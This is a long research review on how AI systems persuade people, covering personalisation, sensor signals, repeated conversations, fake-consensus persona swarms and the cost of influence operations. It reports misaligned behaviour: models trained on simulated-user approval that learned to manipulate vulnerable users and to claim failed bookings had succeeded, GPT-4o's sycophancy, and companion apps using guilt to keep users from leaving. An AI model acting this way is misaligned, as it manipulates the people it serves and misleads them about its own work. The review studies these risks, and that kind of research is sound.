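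Personalisation is an old principle. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains how to address the young, the old and the rich, and good salespeople adjust their pitch to the customer. AI could match messages to people better, because it can write a different one for each of a million people at almost no cost. But personalisation only helps if the personalised message is more persuasive than a good general one, and many studies have compared it with something weaker.

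Four experiments compare personalised AI messages with generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about each participant, such as age, party or occupation, and had it write a 200-word political message for that person. Other participants read a message written without personal facts or one tailored to the wrong facts. Argyle and colleagues also compared personalised and generic messages from GPT-4, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom.

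Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tailored advertisements and appeals to personality or moral values. Most of their studies compared messages that matched the reader with messages that did not, and only the last included a generic advertisement. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Half the opponents could see six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

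| Experiment | Format | Personalised AI compared with generic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, 8,587 people | One political message | 4.8 points against 6.2 (not significant) |
| Argyle and colleagues, two samples of about 1,800 | One political message | No clear difference, with most effects between 2.5 and 4 points |
| Matz and colleagues, final study, 297 people | One advertisement | $117 more offered for a weekend in Rome, no significant gain for sneakers |
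| Salvi and colleagues, 900 people | Short debate | About 49 percent higher odds of agreeing more with the opponent |

Whether personalisation appears to help depends on the comparison. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, personalised messages moved readers by 4.8 points compared with no message, messages tailored to the wrong facts by 3.1, and generic messages by 6.2. Without the generic group, a study could have credited personalisation with an effect that GPT-4 achieved with no information about the reader.

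A personalised message can do worse than a general one because tailoring has a cost. The general message can use the argument that works best on most people, while the personalised one may drop it for an argument that seems to suit this reader. Suppose the model guesses correctly what will suit the reader with probability *p*. A correct guess adds *g* points to the effect of the general message, and a wrong guess takes away *l* points:

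**gain from personalising = p × g − (1 − p) × l**

If a correct guess adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 2, the model has to be right more than two thirds of the time to gain anything on average. Wrong guesses do seem to weaken messages, since those tailored to the wrong facts were 3.1 points less effective than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or treat members of a group, such as Democrats, as if they all held the same opinions. Giving it more facts about the reader did not reliably help.

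Tailoring may also change how a message presents its case more than the case itself. When Argyle and colleagues summarised each text in one sentence, the core arguments were much the same whether or not GPT-4 had information about the reader.

The debates by Salvi and colleagues are the best evidence that AI can gain from personal facts. When GPT-4 had facts about the participants, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who lacked those facts. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22 percent higher, which was not a significant difference. Human opponents who saw the facts did no better than those who didn't. GPT-4 can't have won by saying more, because it was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage and produced shorter texts than people did.

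This looks like better selection, but it isn't clear what GPT-4 selected. Its texts had a very similar mix of tone, pronouns and analytical language whether or not it had the personal facts. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the difference between the versions was only just significant (P = 0.04). Participants also had to argue for an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions in every condition except personalised GPT-4. The advantage could be smaller in ordinary conversations, where nobody has to defend a position.

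Matz and colleagues' results depend on the product and the measure. Their participants said what they would pay but did not buy anything. In an earlier preregistered study, people rated matched messages higher, but the messages did not significantly change what they said they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) measured how persuasive people found personality-matched political advertisements. Those ratings may not predict whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

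Two of the researchers behind the advertising studies questioned the political result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it does not show that personalisation is ineffective. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they regard their estimate as a lower bound.

Tests from 2026 have not settled whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. Caffier and colleagues divided participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and showed them charity posts written for their own group, for a different group or for everyone. The first experiment found mainly that posts aimed at the wrong group did worse, while the second found a gain from personalisation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people received advice about a fictional situation from an AI that argued against expert recommendations. The most persuasive version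 of the AI had a neutral tone and did not tailor its answers.

Conversations give a model more chances to use personal information, but that may not make it more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that personalisation added little in *The levers of political persuasion*, whether the researchers put personal facts in the instructions, trained the model on them or used a personalised reward model. To show that personalisation generally increases persuasion, researchers would need to compare personalised and generic conversations of equal length on many topics, then replicate the result with new people.

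### Reading signals that people cannot see

Unlike personal facts, a listener's reactions change from one sentence to the next. People follow these reactions by watching for a frown or a smile. A machine with sensors can also track heart rate and pupil size, which gives it information that a human persuader lacks.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people in virtual reality headsets. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of them, the model received measurements of how much the participant's heart rate and pupils had varied since its last message. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

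Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or 9.5 points out of 100 (interval about 1 to 18). Replies were about equally long with and without the signals, so length does not explain the difference.

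The signals may not be what made the model more persuasive, though. The version with signals also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt to it, which the version without them lacked. It also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 percent of its replies per conversation, compared with 92 percent without the signals. A more assertive chatbot might have persuaded people just as well without any sensors.

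A better control would give the model the same instructions but another participant's heart rate and pupil data. If the model still persuaded more people when it had the listener's own data, the gain would come from accurate information about the listener. Even that would count as better selection with a new kind of input, because people already adjust their arguments to a listener's reactions.

### What AI does without instructions to persuade

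If language models had picked up unusual persuasive methods during training, these might appear even when nobody tells the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models in everyday conversations. They took 40 requests for advice or information from Reddit, covering marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of difficult subjects. A model then played the user in 6,000 simulated conversations. In some, the AI being tested had ordinary instructions, and in others it was told to be persuasive. Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

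Under ordinary instructions, 99.96 percent of the models' replies contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3 percent. The models also cited evidence, including statistics, more often than people did. In conversations about mental health, they shifted towards encouragement, which appeared in 53.1 percent of replies.

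For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4 percent contained a technique from the list, and 22.6 percent contained a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and on the experiences of non-experts. When told to persuade, the models used logical appeals even more often (77.4 percent) and rarely encouraged users to reflect (3.7 percent).

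The models used familiar techniques, but in a different mix and with more of them per reply than people used. Reply length may explain part of this, since a long answer has room for several techniques and a Reddit comment can be a single joke. The audit did not measure whether any reply changed someone's mind.

The models used 35 of the 40 techniques and people used 27, but this doesn't show that AI has a wider range, because the researchers labelled about 20 times as many AI replies, giving rare techniques many more chances to appear. More importantly, a fixed list cannot reveal a technique missing from it. If a model used statistics in a new way, the researchers would still label it "evidence". To find new methods, readers would need to mark persuasive passages before checking whether a known label fits.

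### Tactics that training selects

Training on user feedback can produce tactics that no developer asked for. A model writes varied replies, users approve of some of them, and training makes similar replies more common. The process favours whatever the approved replies share, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Training on engagement works the same way, but it rewards longer conversations or more frequent visits instead of approval.

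Training can quickly amplify a small advantage in user approval. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's replies flatter the user, and that users approve of 80 percent of the flattering replies and 60 percent of the others. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each kind's share of replies by an amount proportional to its approval rate. The ratio of flattering to other replies then grows by a third per round, and after 16 rounds about half of all replies are flattering, even though nobody instructed the model to flatter.

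In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking services. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The users were played by other language models, so the experiment shows what behaviour training can select but not how well the manipulation would work on people.

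A milder case later occurred in a real product, GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to this behavior.

People have long used flattery and lies, and confidence tricksters have always looked for vulnerable targets. Training AI on user feedback adds a way to find out which tactics get approval from which users, without anyone having to understand why. This improves the choice among existing tactics, although users may approve of a reply that did not change their minds.

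Training on feedback also doesn't always make a model more persuasive. It added almost nothing in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, but the reward model in *The levers of political persuasion* did help.

A system can also learn from results without retraining. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI insurance seller that records, turn by turn, how well each strategy worked on a particular customer profile, along with the concessions made in earlier conversations. Before replying, it retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from this history. Experienced human insurance agents keep similar notes, but probably not for every turn of a conversation.

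#### Appeals when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. The apps responded to roughly two out of five with an emotional appeal to stay. Some appeals made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some were written as if the user could not leave.

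The researchers then tested these appeals in experiments with American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment, and some of the appeals made them more inclined to leave the app for good.

Most people have heard such appeals from a friend who did not want them to leave. Hinting that the user will miss something resembles Cialdini's scarcity principle, and guilt is an ordinary appeal to emotion. An app can make these appeals to every user at every goodbye, without the embarrassment a person would feel, so it uses a known technique more often than people could sustain.

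The appeals also may not come from engagement training. A developer could have written them into the instructions, or the model could have imitated clingy characters in its training text. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after engagement training, using the same instructions. To count as new, a method would have to appear only after that training and be one that readers cannot match to any known appeal.

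### Imitating agreement among many people

A group of fake accounts can create the appearance of wide agreement, which a single chatbot can only claim exists. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe how one operator could control many AI personas, each with its own name, memory and writing style. The personas could join different online communities, support the same claim in different words and adjust their posts according to how people respond. To a reader, they would seem to be many people who had reached the same conclusion independently.

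Apparent independence is valuable because independent opinions carry more information than copies. Suppose people are twice as likely to recommend a good restaurant as a bad one. One recommendation then doubles the odds that the restaurant is good, and ten independent recommendations multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten accounts that repeat one operator's opinion should only double the odds, but readers who don't know about the operator may treat them as ten separate people. Few readers would do this calculation, but many take agreement as a sign that something is true.

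Networks of fake accounts rely on social proof, a principle Cialdini described in 1984. People have run these networks for years, but they needed many workers to write the posts and keep the identities apart. AI could replace much of that labour and make the personas more consistent and harder to detect. This would be a large change in cost and quantity, but it would not be a new principle.

The article is a warning with proposals for defence, and it doesn't measure how far such a group would shift opinions. An experiment could show participants the same arguments, at the same total length, from either one account or many that seem independent. A larger effect from the many accounts would confirm that simulated agreement persuades. To find out whether AI simulates agreement more persuasively than people do, researchers would also need a group of accounts run by human workers.

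### The case for undiscovered methods

The strongest case for new methods is that AI could find them through a deliberate search. People have tried only a tiny share of the possible ways to arrange an argument, and they mostly copy what already seems to work. In the board game Go, programs that learned by trial and error found strong moves that experts had considered mistakes, and people might have overlooked effective persuasive methods in a similar way.

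AI can also collect far more experience than a person can. The canvassers who competed against AI had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would match 10,000 such careers daily. If even a small share of those conversations showed whether the user had changed their mind, training could detect patterns too faint for one canvasser to notice.

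Such patterns might have no name, because an effective tactic could consist of many small choices, such as when to concede a point, which fact to mention first and how long to wait before asking for agreement. A reader would see only a sensible, well-written conversation. Existing research would be unlikely to detect such a tactic, because most of it measures whether people were persuaded but not how. Hölbling and colleagues found that studies of AI persuasion almost never measured the psychological processes behind the effect.

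This creates a problem for the strict definition of a new method, which requires a technique that someone can describe. A tactic that nobody can put into words would not count, even if it worked extremely well. It would still matter, so researchers have to test its effect separately from whether anyone can describe it.

Comparisons that limit how much the AI can write can test for new methods without anyone having to recognise the tactic, because they measure results. If current models had a powerful hidden method that worked in short messages, they should still clearly outperform people when held to human length and speed. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, they did not clearly outperform coached debaters under those limits. GPT-4 was not reliably better than ordinary people in the short debates when it had no personal facts, and GPT-4.5 had only a small lead over human writers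 in the charity posts of at most 280 characters.

These results make a large hidden advantage unlikely for the models and settings tested. They are much weaker evidence about what a dedicated search could find. The AI that faced the debaters was instructed to persuade by providing information, so it was unlikely to try unusual methods. The limits on reply length also ruled out any method that needs long replies.

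In the experiment with sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues told the shopping assistant to conceal that it was persuading people. It became much less persuasive, apparently because it could no longer promote books openly. It still steered more people to sponsored books than a neutral chat did, so subtle persuasion worked too. This is only indirect evidence about hidden tactics, because the assistant was following an instruction and had not been through a long search for subtle tactics that work.

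A search for persuasive methods would also be harder than a search for good moves in Go. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. Persuasion requires people, who respond slowly and inconsistently, and their approval or continued attention may be a poor measure of whether their opinions changed. Simulated people would respond faster, but a model trained on them might discover only what persuades the simulation. Caffier and colleagues point out that other research has found it difficult to simulate individual behaviour reliably.

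Existing experiments and catalogues of persuasive methods can't rule out methods that nobody has discovered. Researchers could test for such methods directly by training a model on measured changes of opinion while keeping the length, speed and number of its replies fixed. They would then compare it with the best human persuaders and with a version of the same model without this training, under the same limits, using new participants and issues not included in the training. If the trained model were more persuasive, independent readers would try to describe what it did differently, and human persuaders would try to use their description.

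If the humans improved and the technique was not in any catalogue, it would be a new method in the strict sense. If nobody could describe the technique, researchers could have another model rewrite the successful conversations, changing only the order of the arguments in one version and only the wording in another. They could then see which change removes the advantage.

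## Do the effects last, and do repeated contacts add up?

A conversation with AI usually loses more than half of its effect on political opinions within a month, although a small part can last for most of a year. Researchers can still largely only guess whether further conversations add to what remains. In theory, monthly conversations could raise the effect by two thirds or multiply it nearly sixfold. The studies described here in which people talked to AI repeatedly did not measure persuasion in a way that could show which figure is right.

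### How much of the effect remains

Two large experiments found that similar shares of the persuasive effect remained after a month. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained for participants' first chats and 42 percent for their second. The other experiment was about the 2024 US presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary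 in *Nature*.

Corrections of false beliefs seem to last longer than changes in political views. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the reduction was just as large two months later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares AI dialogue with textbook-style corrections of common myths. The AI's advantage had shrunk after two months, but both groups still had more accurate beliefs than a control group. One possible reason for the difference is that few people come across new evidence for a myth after someone has refuted it, whereas anyone who follows the news keeps hearing arguments about immigration or taxes.

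The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to a new survey, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversation (median ten). AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

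| What the conversation changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Support for a US presidential candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Opinions on British policies (AI, expert comparison) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Opinions on the same policies (human persuaders) | 5–10 months | 5%, possibly none |
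| Donations to Save the Children | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, though the human estimate is so uncertain that the true human share could be anything from zero to about a quarter. This bears on where AI's advantage comes from. If AI persuades by delivering claims faster than people can examine them, its effect might fade sooner than a human's, because opinions that people change without much thought tend to be less stable. In absolute terms, AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people from the AI and human groups returned at similar rates, and AI's lead remained after correcting for who dropped out.

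When given a new bonus to donate from, people who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 points more to Save the Children than those who had talked with canvassers (interval from 2.2 points less to 5.0 points more). The charity still has the money from the first round. Fading matters much less to a persuader who needs one immediate act, such as a signature, than to one who needs a vote in six months or a gift every month.

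How long the effects last also varies with the kind of attitude. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, reports that a conversation made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), by contrast, one conversation reduced polarisation only briefly. Two weeks is too short to compare fairly with the other results, since an effect could last that long and still be mostly gone after ten months.

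### What repetition could add on paper

Suppose that someone has one conversation a month on the same issue, that each adds *E* points, and that a share *q* of whatever has built up survives until the next. The second conversation then brings the total to *E* + *qE*, the third to *E* + *qE* + *q*²*E*, and so on:

**effect just after conversation n = E × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)**

As the conversations continue, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero and the effect settles at *E* ÷ (1 − *q*). If 40 percent of the effect survives each month, as the one-month results suggest, the total goes from *E* to 1.4*E* to 1.56*E* and levels off at about 1.7*E*. A campaign that talked to a voter just before the election would therefore gain only about 0.7*E* more by also holding nine earlier conversations.

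The ten-month result gives a much higher figure. If the effect falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months at a constant rate, the share that survives each month is the tenth root of 1.9 ÷ 12.9, or about 0.826. The accumulated effect then settles at 5.7*E*.

Neither monthly rate fits the other measurement. If only 40 percent of the effect remained after each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. If 82.6 percent remained, the one-month follow-ups should have found about twice as much of the effect as they did. Most likely, the rate isn't constant, and people lose much of the change in the first few weeks and the rest slowly. But the figures also come from different experiments, with different models and participants, and the ten-month estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval alone allows a final level anywhere from 3.4*E* to 7.8*E*.

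If the effect fades more slowly over time, one curve can fit both results. The middle row of the table uses a power law with 40 percent of the effect left after one month and 15 percent after ten months.

| Assumption about fading | After 10 monthly conversations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 1.7*E* | 1.7*E* |
| The loss slows over time | 3.0*E* | Keeps rising slowly |
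| 82.6% survives each month | 4.9*E* | 5.7*E* |

The largest figure can't be right for an effect as big as the one in the expert comparison. With *E* at 12.9 points, 5.7*E* is 74 points, so an audience that started at an average of 40 would end at 114 on a scale that stops at 100. A more realistic assumption is that each conversation closes the same share of the remaining distance to 100. For an audience at 40, 12.9 points is 21.5 percent of the distance, and the formula becomes:

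**long-run effect = E ÷ (1 − q × (1 − 0.215))**

This gives 2.8*E* for the higher survival rate and 1.5*E* for the lower one, so the limit of the scale alone halves the large estimate and barely changes the small one. There is a hint in the expert comparison that the room people have left to move on the scale matters. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th.

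All these calculations also assume that a tenth conversation would be as persuasive as the first if people's views could still shift as far. That is doubtful, because the AI can't teach people facts they already remember, and those who were easiest to persuade may have shifted already. But a second conversation might also remind people of arguments they had half forgotten and make those arguments harder to forget again, in which case two conversations would have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. We can't tell from data on single conversations which of these happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

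### What happened when people kept talking to AI

In the Talk2AI study, 770 Italian adults talked with an AI model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and the same subject throughout, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that convictions mostly stayed stable. Ratings typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next, and people who began with strong convictions rarely lost them.

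The study's design can't support the conclusion that repetition achieves little. It had no comparison group without AI. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show any change which that conversation caused. The models also had no position to argue for. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, then keep their replies to about 100 words and stay on the subject (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). A participant could therefore have received four weeks of criticism from a model that never tried to persuade them. Participants also saw suggestions for how to challenge the AI.

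The sample is also selective, since only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything to the required standard. Those who found the conversations irritating may have been more likely to drop out. Participants who trusted language models more reported more change in their views, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that AI persuades only susceptible people. But these are correlations with self-reported change, and people who trust AI may be more willing to credit it with influencing them.

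In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used more frequent contact and proper random assignment, but they studied a different question. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. Of their 3,534 British participants, 2,028 talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

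Half the participants in the trials discussed British policy debates, but the trials did not test arguments for a position on an issue. The closest result to a persuasive effect is a change in beliefs about AI itself. After a month, belief that AI really is conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked with relationship-seeking versions than among those who had talked with relationship-avoiding versions. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Within each group, people were randomly assigned to a version, so the AI's behaviour caused the 4.9-point difference.

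It is less clear that repetition produced the larger effect. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or to a month of them. The daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations, while the others answered four weeks after they had last talked to the AI. An effect that appeared after one conversation and faded within a month would produce the same pattern as one that needed twenty conversations to build up.

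The trials provide better evidence on whether people would keep coming back. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, their sadness at the end of the conversations grew, and about 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. People who had talked with relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If these habits carry over to ordinary life, a companion app could have many more opportunities to persuade than a campaign that has to find its audience, even if no single conversation becomes more effective.

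Repeated use may also change how much people rely on the AI's judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged news items with and without an AI's help. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with its help. But by the fourth week, they did 15.3 points worse on new items they judged alone just after using it, mainly because they missed more of the false ones. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI stopped looking closely themselves.

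Growing reliance of this kind could make each conversation more persuasive than the last, and the arithmetic above does not include that effect. Trust can also fall, as it did in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz experiment when Claude argued for wrong answers.

#### A lasting change in moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion and included a control. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a control chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

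When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 when participants returned after 14 to 16 days. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings for the control scenarios hardly changed. The paper's summary describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

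Another reason for caution is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again, because they were extreme partly by chance. The control scenarios averaged about 5.5, where upward and downward drifts would roughly cancel out, so their stability doesn't show that the other ratings would have been stable without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario would be a simpler remedy.

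*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports more mixed results. A chatbot that favoured fixed moral rules made people more inclined to judge by rules, but this effect had partly faded by the follow-up. The effect of a chatbot that favoured judging acts by their consequences did not fade significantly. The follow-ups in both studies tested whether the effects lasted, but not what a second or third attempt to change the same judgement would have added.

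### Hearing the same case again

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge whether plausible statements were true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Statements that appeared every time came to seem truer, whether they were true or false. This helps anyone who can keep repeating a claim, although believing a fact is not the same as supporting a policy.

Repeating a whole argument too many times can make it less persuasive. In experiments published in 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same recorded message one, three or five times. Agreement first rose and then fell, while the number of objections did the opposite. Apparently, a few repetitions help people take in an argument, but further ones bore or irritate them and they start looking for faults.

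Contact over a longer period doesn't always follow this curve. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how often people saw advertisements about distracted driving over nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the message and provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressuring them. They didn't cause fatigue or change attitudes. Most reactions stayed level, but anger increased with each exposure.

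The effect of repetition also depends on the audience. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to follow with repetition and became more supportive of measures against climate change. Those who viewed it unfavourably found them harder to follow and more exhausting, and their support fell. An average over both groups could show no effect of repetition even though their support moved in opposite directions. Repetition may therefore reduce support among the people whose views a persuader has the most room to change.

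#### Does a new argument each time help?

An AI can make its case differently each time at almost no cost, unlike a television advertisement, which is the same on every showing. It could also remember which objections a person raised last month and answer them. If repetition backfires because people get bored with familiar words, an AI should be able to stay persuasive for longer than any fixed message.

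Advertising researchers have tested this kind of variation with human-written material. David Schumann, Richard Petty and Scott Clemons reported in 1990 that varying an advertisement's look helped persuade people who had little interest in the product, while varying its arguments helped persuade people who had a reason to think about it. Someone who agrees to discuss immigration with a chatbot every month probably belongs to the second group, so rewording the old arguments may not be enough to persuade them.

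An AI will eventually run out of new arguments, though. If it makes dozens of factual claims in its first conversation, it has presumably used many of its best. By the fifth, it would have to repeat itself or use weaker material, and Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment suggests that weak arguments can put off people who are paying attention. Events supply new facts, so varying the arguments should work better on a current controversy than on an old question such as the monarchy.

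Varying the wording also doesn't help with people who object to the persuader itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who were led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Their willingness was only 0.20 standard deviations lower, but that would matter more to a persuader who needs ten conversations than to one who needs only one. Remembering earlier conversations may not help much either. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, access to the user's chat history did not make the AI more engaging or likeable.

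None of the AI experiments described here tests whether varied arguments keep repeated persuasion effective. To test this, researchers would randomly assign people to have one conversation or four monthly conversations about the same policy, with everyone's last conversation on the same date, and survey their opinions a month later. In the four-conversation group, some people would hear the same main arguments each time and others would hear new ones. Another group would get the same amount of text as the four conversations in one long session, to separate the effect of repeated contact from the effect of more text. The control group would have four neutral conversations.

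If the effects add together and 40 percent of each survives each month, a conversation worth 10 points would leave 4 points after a month, and four conversations held a month apart would leave 6.5 points a month after the last one. An experiment as precise as the one that slowed the AI down would very probably detect that difference if enough people came back for all four conversations.

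## Does cheaper production reach and move more people?

AI has helped at least one propaganda site publish more, but it is much less clear that cheaper text has brought anyone a larger audience. Getting people's attention usually costs more than writing the text. When researchers compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with advertisements, the result depended heavily on how many people would agree to talk to a chatbot. A company whose assistant people already use every day doesn't have to recruit them.

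### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin bases his argument on how much reach and persuasiveness vary in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Wider reach should therefore usually add more than a stronger message, as it did in the invented example of a message with a million readers.

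Other evidence fits this. In the experiment with 24 language models, a message two standard deviations better than average, which would beat about 98 percent of the others, would move readers by 12.6 points, a little over twice as far as the average one. The number of views a message gets varies much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company has banned, describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

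Persuasiveness matters more when the persuader can't easily widen the audience. Someone who needs to convince a particular committee gains nothing from other readers. It also matters when the persuader pays for every view, because a message that works twice as well then persuades twice as many people for the same money. A large audience is less useful if most of it already agrees.

Because views are spread so unevenly across posts, publishing more could still help by raising the chance that at least one post becomes popular. Suppose each post has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming popular. A propagandist who publishes 1,000 posts then has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if success depends mainly on who posts, the chances are not independent, and a thousand posts from an account that nobody follows may all fail.

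### More content does not create more attention

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most of this material, often because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. These users can already find as much as they want, and AI doesn't give people more time to read.

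They make a similar point about quality. Because reliable content is far more common than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misleading content to gain more overall. They also expect the cost of reaching people to remain the bottleneck, whatever happens to the cost of writing.

Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that flooding the internet with content is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust and can't control what they see. But people still often turn to mainstream media, even if they don't trust it much. The argument about demand also applies less well to persuasion that uses facts. A campaign for a higher minimum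 wage doesn't need an audience that wants false stories, though it still has to compete for attention.

Cheaper writing helps a campaign more when writing takes up a larger share of its budget. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimated that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of generating content by up to 70 percent. Suppose a campaign spends $20 of every $100 on writing and the rest on distribution. A 70 percent saving on writing frees $14, which buys 17.5 percent more distribution. If the campaign had spent $80 on writing and $20 on distribution, the saving would be $56, enough to nearly quadruple distribution.

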